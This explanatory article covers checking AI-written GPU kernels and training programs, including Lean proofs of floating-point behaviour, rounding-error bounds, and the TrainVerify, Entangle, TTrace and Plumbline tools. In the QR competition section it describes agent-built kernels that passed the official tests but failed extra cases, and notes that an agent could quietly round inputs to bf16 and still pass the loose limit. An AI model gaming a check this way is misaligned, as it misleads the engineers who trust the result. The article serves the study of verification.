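This code returns −0.0 unchanged where the specification returns +0.0, because −0.0 is not less than 0.0. The two zeros compare as equal, so no tolerance test can distinguish them. The difference matters only if later code compares the bits or divides by the result, which gives −∞ instead of +∞.

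In this kernel, the difference may never occur. A sum rounded to the nearest number is −0.0 only if both terms are −0.0. A tiny nonzero sum cannot round to zero, because fp32 can represent it exactly, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) notes. If the running total starts at +0.0 and the GPU rounds each product before adding it, y is never −0.0. The rejected kernel may have been correct on every input, though proving that would have taken a longer argument.

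Opus then changed `<` to `<=`, which made the code match the specification on every input. The system still rejected it because its automation could not prove that the code matched the specification's maximum. A rejection alone does not show that a kernel is wrong.

In the softmax task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra wrote code that used CUDA's `fmaxf` to find the largest score in each row. If one of its two arguments is NaN, `fmaxf` returns the other, but the specification's maximum returns NaN. The system rejected all five of the model's attempts for this reason.

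Browne and colleagues conclude that the kernel and the reference disagree on any row containing a NaN. That is true of the maximum, but not of the softmax output on a real GPU. Take the scores 1, NaN and 2:

- The specification's maximum is NaN, so all three exponentials are E(NaN).
- The kernel's maximum is 2, so its exponentials are E(−1), E(NaN) and E(0).

An ordinary exponential returns NaN when its input is NaN. The kernel's sum and all three outputs are then NaN, as in the specification. The proof fails because E is uninterpreted, so Lean cannot derive that E(NaN) is NaN.

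Dropping a NaN is more serious in a ReLU, where `fmaxf(y, 0.0f)` turns NaN into an ordinary zero and can hide an overflow that an engineer would otherwise notice. Opus avoided `fmaxf` in its ReLU for this reason.

The last example is ELU, an activation function that computes e^x − 1 for negative inputs. GPT-5.6 Terra used `__expf`, CUDA's faster and less accurate exponential. The translator gives `__expf` its own symbol, unrelated to E, so the proof failed and the model switched back to `expf` in the next round.

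This difference is the most likely of the three to matter, because it can change the result for ordinary inputs. `__expf` multiplies x by log₂ e and then computes a power of 2, and rounding that product causes a relative error of up to about |x|·u. At x = −10, this is 6 × 10⁻⁷, far below KernelBench's tolerance. This would hardly affect accuracy, but a sampling engine that used `__expf` would no longer match, bit for bit, a training engine that used `expf`.

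### Results on 30 tasks

Browne and colleagues chose 30 KernelBench tasks that their translators could handle and ran each model once on the whole set:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Opus 5: semantic proof | Opus 5: both checks | GPT-5.6 Terra: semantic proof | GPT-5.6 Terra: both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation functions | 11 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Matrix products | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
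| Matrix product plus other steps | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax and norms | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 22 | 18 | 11 |

Each model passed the VerCors safety check on 23 tasks. The sets of tasks differ, since the paper's table shows that Opus passed on five matrix products and GPT-5.6 Terra on six, but the paper's text describes the sets as identical.

Many of the safety failures came from the annotations. In one matrix multiplication, Opus's first kernel was safe, but VerCors could confirm this only after the model, without changing the kernel, stated the buffer sizes and repeated them inside the loops.

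Differences in proving skill explain part of the gap in semantic proofs. GPT-5.6 Terra failed on five activation functions mainly because its kernels were close to the specification but not bit-identical. The paper's appendix attributes much of the gap on the harder tasks to the prover agent running out of time. The system deletes its library of proved facts after each task, so the agents had to re-prove one routine fact about writing to an array in more than 50 of the 60 runs.

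### Why most fast kernels cannot pass

The semantic proof covers the sequential version of the kernel. Applying it to the CUDA code means trusting the translator, the VerCors result and NVIDIA's compiler, which may merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation. VerCors also relies on preconditions written by the agent, and these may not cover every way someone might launch the kernel.

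The reduction order is a bigger restriction. The specification of a matrix product adds the products one at a time in a loop. As with CompCert, a program that changes this order returns different bits and fails. This excludes kernels that divide a sum among threads or use tensor cores, which add products in a different order. It also excludes FlashAttention, whose repeated rescaling changes the rounding.

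PyTorch itself would usually fail to match TorchLean's definition of the operation, because on a GPU it calls fast libraries that add numbers in a different order. The theorem therefore shows that a kernel matches that definition, but not that it returns the same bits as the PyTorch program it replaces.

One of the 30 tasks is the matrix-vector product for which Martínez and Sorensen's simple loop failed KernelBench's test. Both models obtained semantic proofs for this task because the specification describes a simple loop. The version with Kahan summation would fail the proof, so requiring identical values favours the less accurate kernel here.

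### Does Lean check everything?

The paper's statements about its SMT solver are hard to reconcile. The abstract says that floating-point proofs are "always checked via the Lean kernel", Lean's core proof checker. But a later passage says that the system trusts the SMT solver's result. If it does, a bug in the solver could make the system accept a false theorem.

According to another passage, the system accepts a round's proof, and any new lemma, only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that a theorem that uses any other axiom is only as reliable as that axiom. Velvet calls the solver through Lean-auto, which by default does not turn the solver's answer into a Lean proof. A proof that relies on such an answer should therefore show an extra axiom and fail the audit.

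All three statements can be true if the accepted proofs never needed the solver. Velvet first tries `grind`, an automatic method whose proofs Lean does check. In Tan's *Loom discussion* (2025), an online thread about the framework Velvet is built on, Gladshtein wrote that `grind` solved almost all of the team's goals. Alternatively, the audit may have covered only the proofs that the prover agent completed, in which case automatic proofs such as the one for sigmoid could depend on the solver.

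The paper does not settle this. Anyone with the proofs could settle it by using Lean to list the axioms behind each theorem, but Browne and colleagues have released their code only to reviewers. Gladshtein and colleagues note that Velvet could use another library, Lean-SMT, to rebuild the solver's proofs inside Lean. The safety check would still depend on an SMT solver, because VerCors uses one.

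### Proving a limit on the error

A kernel that reorders a sum can still satisfy a proved error bound, because the bound limits only the distance from the exact result. numoracle calculates such bounds for tested inputs, whereas a machine-checked theorem can cover every input in a range.

Suppose a kernel computes s = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ in fp32, with all four inputs between −1 and 1. It rounds three times, so the computed value is

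ŝ = (x₁y₁(1 + δ₁) + x₂y₂(1 + δ₂)) · (1 + δ₃),

where each δ lies between −u and u. Subtracting the exact value gives

ŝ − s = x₁y₁(δ₁ + δ₃ + δ₁δ₃) + x₂y₂(δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₂δ₃).

Neither product is larger than 1 in size, so

|ŝ − s| ≤ 2(2u + u²) = 4u + 2u² ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

This leaves out products too small for fp32's normal range. The relative error of such a product can exceed u, but its absolute error is at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰, half the smallest positive fp32 number. Allowing for this error in both products adds about 2⁻¹⁴⁹ to the bound. The proof also has to rule out overflow, which is easy here because the inputs are small.

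Several tools automate this kind of argument. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, survey them:

- **Gappa** works out ranges for the values and errors in a program and produces a proof that Rocq can check.
- **FPTaylor** treats each δ as a variable. In the example, it would bound the terms with a single δ, which contribute 4u, and then the products of two δs, which contribute 2u². The proof assistant HOL Light can check its certificates.
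- **VCFloat2** derives bounds inside Rocq and can connect them to proofs about C programs.

Researchers have used such tools on real CPU code for years. *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (2011) presents a proof, partly written with Gappa, that covers the rounding errors in a C program for simulating waves.

These automatic tools work best on short calculations without loops. *An Abstraction-guided Approach to Scalable and Rigorous Floating-Point Error Analysis* (2020) found that FPTaylor could not handle large expressions, and introduced Satire, which can. But *Satire* (2025) ignores products of two δs, so its results are very good estimates but not complete proofs.

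Long sums need a theorem that holds for any length n. LAProof, a Rocq library, contains such theorems for dot products and matrix products, and links a sparse matrix-vector product to C code. Fountoulakis and colleagues have been using AI agents to build VSCL, a similar library in Lean with about 1.7 million lines. Its bound for matrix multiplication builds on a bound for matrix-vector products, which builds on one for dot products.

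An error bound can also show that rounding will not change a decision. *Spec2Weights* (2026) carries such a bound through the layers of a small network. If the exact output clears a decision threshold by more than the bound, fp32 gives the same decision in every reduction order.

For example, suppose an output is the sum of 1,000 weighted inputs and a bias, and the absolute values of these terms add up to 50. The fp32 error is at most γ₁₀₀₁ · 50 ≈ 0.003. If the exact score is 0.01 above the threshold, reordering the additions cannot change the decision. With TF32 matrix units, rounding the weights and inputs alone could move the score by about 0.05, so the guarantee would not hold.

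### A proved bound for a real GPU kernel

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a machine-checked rounding bound for a real GPU kernel. Fountoulakis and colleagues name none in their survey, and describe linking VSCL's theorems to compiled kernels as future work.

One argument for proofs about floating-point values comes from an audit of a summer 2026 competition run by GPU MODE, a community of GPU developers. The task was QR factorization, which splits a matrix A into an orthogonal matrix Q and an upper triangular matrix R. Some entrants built their kernels with AI agents. The winning kernel was 107 times as fast as the baseline, which calls NVIDIA's routine.

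The top five kernels passed all of the competition's tests. Fountoulakis and colleagues then ran each kernel on 1,050 more test cases, using the same generator and the same checker. All five failed at least three cases, and the winner failed 155, sometimes returning infinities or NaNs. The baseline passed every case. A proof that a kernel meets the competition's error limit on every valid input would have ruled out these failures.

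But the limit itself may be too loose to show that a kernel is accurate. The competition requires

‖R − QᵀA‖₁ ≤ 20 · n · 2⁻²³ · ‖A‖₁,

where n is the size of the matrix and ‖·‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute values. For n = 2,048, this allows a relative error of about 0.005, slightly more than the unit roundoff of bf16. When the researchers rounded the inputs to bf16 before calling NVIDIA's routine, the checker rejected only 49 of 450 results for matrices of size 1,024 and above. An agent could round its inputs in this way and often still stay within the limit. Fountoulakis and colleagues therefore treat exceeding a proved bound as grounds for rejecting a kernel, but do not treat staying within it as enough to accept one.

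Parts of a GPU proof already exist. TorchLean can combine the error bounds of single operations into a bound for a whole network, and *FloatLib* (2026) defines floating-point arithmetic in Lean for user-defined formats, which could include the narrow formats GPUs use. But VSCL's bounds assume that no operation overflows or underflows, and *TorchLean* does not establish the link to real hardware. A proof for a fast kernel would also need an accuracy guarantee for the GPU's exponential and a precise description of how its tensor cores add. Researchers have described this addition for three generations of NVIDIA's tensor cores, but chip makers do not always publish these details.

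## TrainVerify: checking a rewritten training program

A training program can train the wrong model even if every kernel in it is correct. In each training step, the program runs the model forward on a batch of data and computes the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. It then works backward to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, and an optimizer such as Adam uses the gradients to update the weights. Large models need hundreds or thousands of GPUs, so the program must also divide the tensors among them and combine the partial results.

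AI agents now write these programs too. In *ForgeTrain*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build complete training engines for seven combinations of model and hardware. The engines ran 4.7% to 33.2% faster than the established frameworks they replaced.

### Which parts have a reference

Most parts of a training program have something to compare with, but a whole training run usually does not:

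| Part | Reference | How closely it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass and loss | the model's official code on one device | within rounding |
| Backward pass | the gradients PyTorch derives from that code | within rounding |
| Optimizer | its update formula, recomputed in higher precision | within rounding |
| Division over GPUs | the same model on one device | over the reals, or within rounding |
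| Tokens and labels | the official tokenizer and chat template | exactly |
| Saving and resuming | the state at the moment of saving | bit for bit |
| Random numbers, data order | none, unless both programs follow one fixed rule | exactly, if there is such a rule |
| The whole run | only another run | statistically |

Random numbers decide the initial weights and, in some models, which values to drop during training. A rewrite can draw different numbers, or shuffle the data differently, and still follow the training recipe correctly. To compare the two programs step by step, a tester has to give both the same data and the same random numbers. This doesn't test the new program's own shuffling, so a separate check has to confirm, for example, that it uses every document once.

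Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system at Amazon that checks a training program part by part against most of the references in the table. In September and October 2026, they applied it to five newly released models in three frameworks and found 61 problems. In 32 of these, training continued without an error and the loss kept falling.

One of these programs never trained the model on the token that ends a reply, so the model didn't learn to stop. Another kept its weights in bf16 and used a learning rate of 0.000005, and 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step stayed the same. An Adam step typically moves a weight by about the learning rate. For weights above about 0.002, a step that size is less than half the gap to the next bf16 number, so rounding erases the update.

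### Two graphs of one training step

TrainVerify checks only how a program divides the work among GPUs, but that division is a common source of bugs. In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) counted 79 such bugs in the public records of three training frameworks.

TrainVerify starts with two graphs of a complete training step, in which nodes are operations and edges are tensors. One graph describes the model on a single device, and the other describes the plan for all the GPUs, including the messages between them. Both include the backward pass and the calculation of the global gradient norm, but they reduce the optimizer to a simple local update.

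A record called the lineage connects the two graphs. For each whole tensor, it lists the pieces on different GPUs, which part of the tensor each piece covers, and whether the pieces must be joined, added together or treated as copies.

TrainVerify then replaces the numbers in both graphs with symbols for real numbers and uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether the outputs always correspond. The formulas for a whole language model would be far too long, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into short stages wherever the lineage connects a tensor to its pieces. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs correspond and tries to prove that the outputs do too. If every stage passes, the whole graphs are equivalent. TrainVerify can check the stages in parallel because each proof depends only on the expected correspondence between that stage's inputs.

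### A matrix product on two GPUs

Suppose one entry of a matrix product is

y = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₈₁₉₂b₈₁₉₂,

and two GPUs each add up half of the products. An all-reduce then adds the two partial sums and gives both GPUs the total. According to the lineage, each GPU should end up with a full copy of y.

TrainVerify shrinks the sum to four products, two per GPU. The partial sums are then

p₀ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ and p₁ = a₃b₃ + a₄b₄.

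After the all-reduce, both GPUs hold p₀ + p₁, which equals y for all inputs. If the all-reduce is missing, the first GPU holds only p₀, and the solver can return a counterexample. For instance, when a₃ = b₃ = 1 and all other inputs are zero, y is 1 but the first GPU holds 0.

If the program runs the all-reduce twice, the second run adds two copies of the total, and both GPUs get 2y. With T GPUs, the result is T times the correct value. Wen and colleagues found this mistake in real code for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When eight GPUs shared each layer, one group of weights received eight times its correct gradient.

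A loss curve might barely show such an error, because Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which mostly cancels a constant factor of eight. The error can still distort gradient clipping, which scales down all the gradients when their combined size is too large.

### Why four products can stand for 8,192

Lu and colleagues prove that a result for the small tensors extends to the full-size ones. Most operations in a language model apply the same function to different inputs to compute each output entry. In a matrix product, entry (i, j) combines row i of the first matrix with column j of the second. When i or j increases by one, the input positions shift by a constant amount.

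The starting point and one step in each direction determine a pattern like this. If the two graphs agree at positions 0 and 1 along every dimension for all inputs, they must apply the same function to the same pattern of inputs, so they agree everywhere. For sums, the proof uses induction to extend the result from two terms to any number. The check needs at least two terms because a sum with one term involves no addition.

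The argument would fail for code that treats position 5,000 differently from the rest. TrainVerify can rule this out only because it uses the textbook definition of each operation and does not examine the kernel that implements it. An agent's kernel could contain such a special case, so the kernel needs a separate check, for example with Volta. Operations that don't fit the pattern, such as top-k and word embedding lookup, also need separate treatment.

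### Models, running times and bugs

Lu and colleagues verified plans for six models on one server with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory:

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3, 70B | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3, 405B | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16B | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 236B | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

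Verification time hardly depends on tensor size, because TrainVerify shrinks the tensors. It grows with the number of layers and pieces. Nine hours is short compared with a training run that lasts weeks, but too long to repeat for every candidate in an agent's search.

To test whether TrainVerify catches real mistakes, the researchers took 14 of the 79 bugs and recreated them in a plan for the 8B model. TrainVerify detected each one within a minute. It also found new bugs in nnScaler, the framework that produced the plans. In one, nnScaler's example code split a long text among several GPUs but did not split the table of token positions to match, so each GPU numbered its part as if it were the start of the text.

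The trusted base is large:

- **Both graphs come from nnScaler.** If it misreads the model's code in the same way for both, the error cancels out.
- **Lu and colleagues wrote the symbolic definitions by hand**, about 40 operations in 500 lines, along with the rules for shrinking tensors.
- **The proof ends at the plan.** nnScaler still has to turn the plan into code, and that code relies on kernels and communication libraries that TrainVerify doesn't check.
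- **Z3 has to be right**, since it supplies no separately checkable proof here.

The user can also tell TrainVerify to ignore deliberate approximations. For instance, some training plans for mixture-of-experts models reduce network traffic by sending each token only to experts on certain machines. TrainVerify can replace that step with unrestricted routing before the comparison, but the proof then covers a slightly different plan from the one that runs.

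A bigger obstacle for AI-written code is that TrainVerify needs a graph and its lineage. nnScaler supplies both, but Megatron-LM, where programmers write the distributed code directly, does not. An agent that edits such code would need another way to produce them, and anyone relying on the result would have to trust that step.

### Entangle: rebuilding the original output

*It Takes Two to Entangle* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Entangle, a tool that checks whether the single-device outputs can be rebuilt from the distributed ones just by rearranging pieces and adding them. Entangle goes through the single-device model one operation at a time, applying algebraic rewrite rules until it finds a way to do this. The user only has to specify how the inputs are split. Entangle took 10 to 245 seconds on its test models, which included versions of GPT, Qwen2 and Llama 3.

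The project grew out of bugs at ByteDance. In one case, engineers changed how a model divided its work but kept the old division of the expert weights. The layer should have computed X·A, with the rows of X split into X₁ and X₂. But A was still split by columns into A₁ and A₂, so one GPU computed X₁A₁ and the other X₂A₂. No GPU computed X₁A₂ or X₂A₁. All the tensors had the expected sizes, so checking their shapes could not have caught the error.

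The user has to read the relation that Entangle returns. If the all-reduce missing from the earlier example were the program's last step, y would still equal the sum of the two GPUs' outputs. Entangle allows sums, so it would accept the program and report y = y₀ + y₁. A user who expected a full copy of y on each GPU would have to notice the difference.

Entangle can also reject correct programs, because it assumes that both versions use the same fused kernels and perform their operations in the same order. An agent that fuses operations in only the distributed version would break this assumption. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) uses a related approach to compare models from different frameworks and looks for new rewrite rules during the check.

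### TTrace: comparing the numbers inside one step

Another approach is to run the real code and compare intermediate results. *TTrace* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) runs one training step of a distributed program and one of a single-device version, with the same weights and data. It then reassembles the distributed tensors and compares the activations, gradients and updated weights of each part of the model between the two runs. The model has to fit on one device, so the test normally uses a smaller version.

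For each tensor, TTrace measures the relative difference

‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖,

where A is the reference tensor, B is the reassembled one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

To decide how much difference to allow, it runs the reference a second time with random changes to the input, each about the size of one rounding error. The differences show how much the model magnifies rounding errors at each layer. The two bugs that Jiang and colleagues plotted caused errors around 100 times the size of a rounding error, while a correct program's errors stayed within a few times that size.

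An early mistake affects everything after it, which makes its source hard to find. TTrace therefore repeats the comparison with fresh, identical inputs for every part of the model, so that only the faulty part gives a different output.

TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that the researchers had recreated in NVIDIA's training software, and found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. It detected one of the known bugs in one training step and 54 seconds. Waiting for the loss curves to differ by 3% took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes.

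TTrace can check custom kernels and low-precision arithmetic, neither of which TrainVerify models, but its result covers only the data and settings used in the test. Its error analysis also assumes that layers barely magnify small changes. Jiang and colleagues prove this for transformer layers with newly initialized weights, so its error limits may be less reliable for a partly trained model.

Comparing the distributed program with a single-device run also misses any mistake the two share. For a new type of model, they may share new code that is faulty. Plumbline therefore compares one step's gradients with those from the model's official implementation, run in fp32 on a CPU. It allows a difference of up to four times the measured noise, which is the larger of the variation between repeated runs and the difference between bf16 and fp32.

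This limit leaves little room on either side. Across several models and frameworks, runs without a known defect reached 3.44 times the noise, while the smallest defect that failed the check reached 4.35 times. The second figure excludes defects that passed, so we can't tell from it how many smaller ones the check might have missed.

### Where equivalence stops applying

Some changes to a training program are meant to change the weights it computes, such as replacing Adam with another optimizer, moving from bf16 to FP8, or adding a term to the loss. Comparing the new program with the old one would only confirm that they differ. The rules of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark for training speed, distinguish such changes from equivalent rewrites by requiring entries in the "closed" division to be mathematically equivalent to a reference implementation.

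A tester can still check part of the new program. For a new optimizer, the tester can recompute the updates in fp64 from the optimizer's formula. An FP8 program can be compared with a single-device FP8 reference, as in Jiang and colleagues' tests. These checks show whether the program follows the new recipe, but not whether the recipe trains an equally good model.

TrainVerify, like Volta, ignores number formats, so it would report the bf16 and FP8 versions as equivalent. A numerical test with bf16 tolerances would probably reject the FP8 version. Neither result shows whether training will succeed, because that can depend on errors that build up over thousands of steps, as in the bf16 FlashAttention failure.

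### What loss curves can show

Without a proof that the original and rewritten programs are equivalent, engineers train models with both and compare the results. Two correct runs rarely give the same loss, so engineers first need to know how much the loss varies between correct runs. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which identical training runs with fixed random seeds differed by up to 2.9 percentage points in accuracy.

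Suppose the final loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.004, and a tester trains five models with each program. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

0.004 · √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.0025,

which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.006. If the new program's average loss is 0.001 higher, its true disadvantage is probably no more than 0.007. The tester can accept the program if a loss of that size is tolerable, and should decide this before the runs. Simply finding no significant difference is weak evidence, because a test with few and noisy runs will rarely find one.

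Starting both programs from the same checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, removes much of the noise. Wen and colleagues used repeated runs in this way to confirm a fault in GLM-5.3-Flash. A restart erased the optimizer's step count, which Adam uses to scale its updates. This shifted the loss by as much as 3.7%, whereas runs without a restart stayed within 0.02% of each other.

A falling loss by itself is much weaker evidence. In another of their cases, a program loaded gpt-oss-20b with some weight matrices transposed. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run counted as stable. Comparing the two starting losses would have revealed the error immediately.

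ForgeTrain relies heavily on loss curves. Its agents first write an engine that matches the reference bit for bit, including activations, gradients and optimizer states. One such engine ran at about 80% of Megatron-LM's speed. The agents are then allowed to fuse operations and reorder sums, as long as training quality stays close to the reference. They can edit the engine but not the pass conditions or the reference data. The first stage makes later mistakes easier to locate, but the faster engine is no longer guaranteed to match the reference exactly.

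He and colleagues tested three engines in long training runs. For a 1-billion-parameter model, both programs continued from the same checkpoint for 48,000 steps and finished with losses of 1.3227 and 1.3226. The resulting models' benchmark scores were less alike:

| Benchmark | Reference engine | AI-written engine |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 26.72 | 22.01 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 58.91 | 54.59 |
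| MBPP (programming) | 44.75 | 48.25 |
| Average of all eight | 38.90 | 38.22 |

He and colleagues call the engines interchangeable because the average difference stayed below one point in all three comparisons and did not always favour the same side. This is reasonable evidence against a large, general loss of quality. But each engine has only one score, so it is unclear whether the 4.7-point drop on BBH came from the new engine or from ordinary variation between runs. The engines in these long runs were only 3% to 10% faster than their references, so the builds with the largest speedups were not tested this way.

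More seeds would narrow that uncertainty, but each one requires another full training run, which is rarely affordable for the largest models. They would not reveal a fault that appears only in a larger model or a longer run, and they would not help if the rewrite changed what the loss measures. For example, a program that leaves hard-to-predict tokens out of the loss will report a lower loss on every seed, even if the model it trains is worse.
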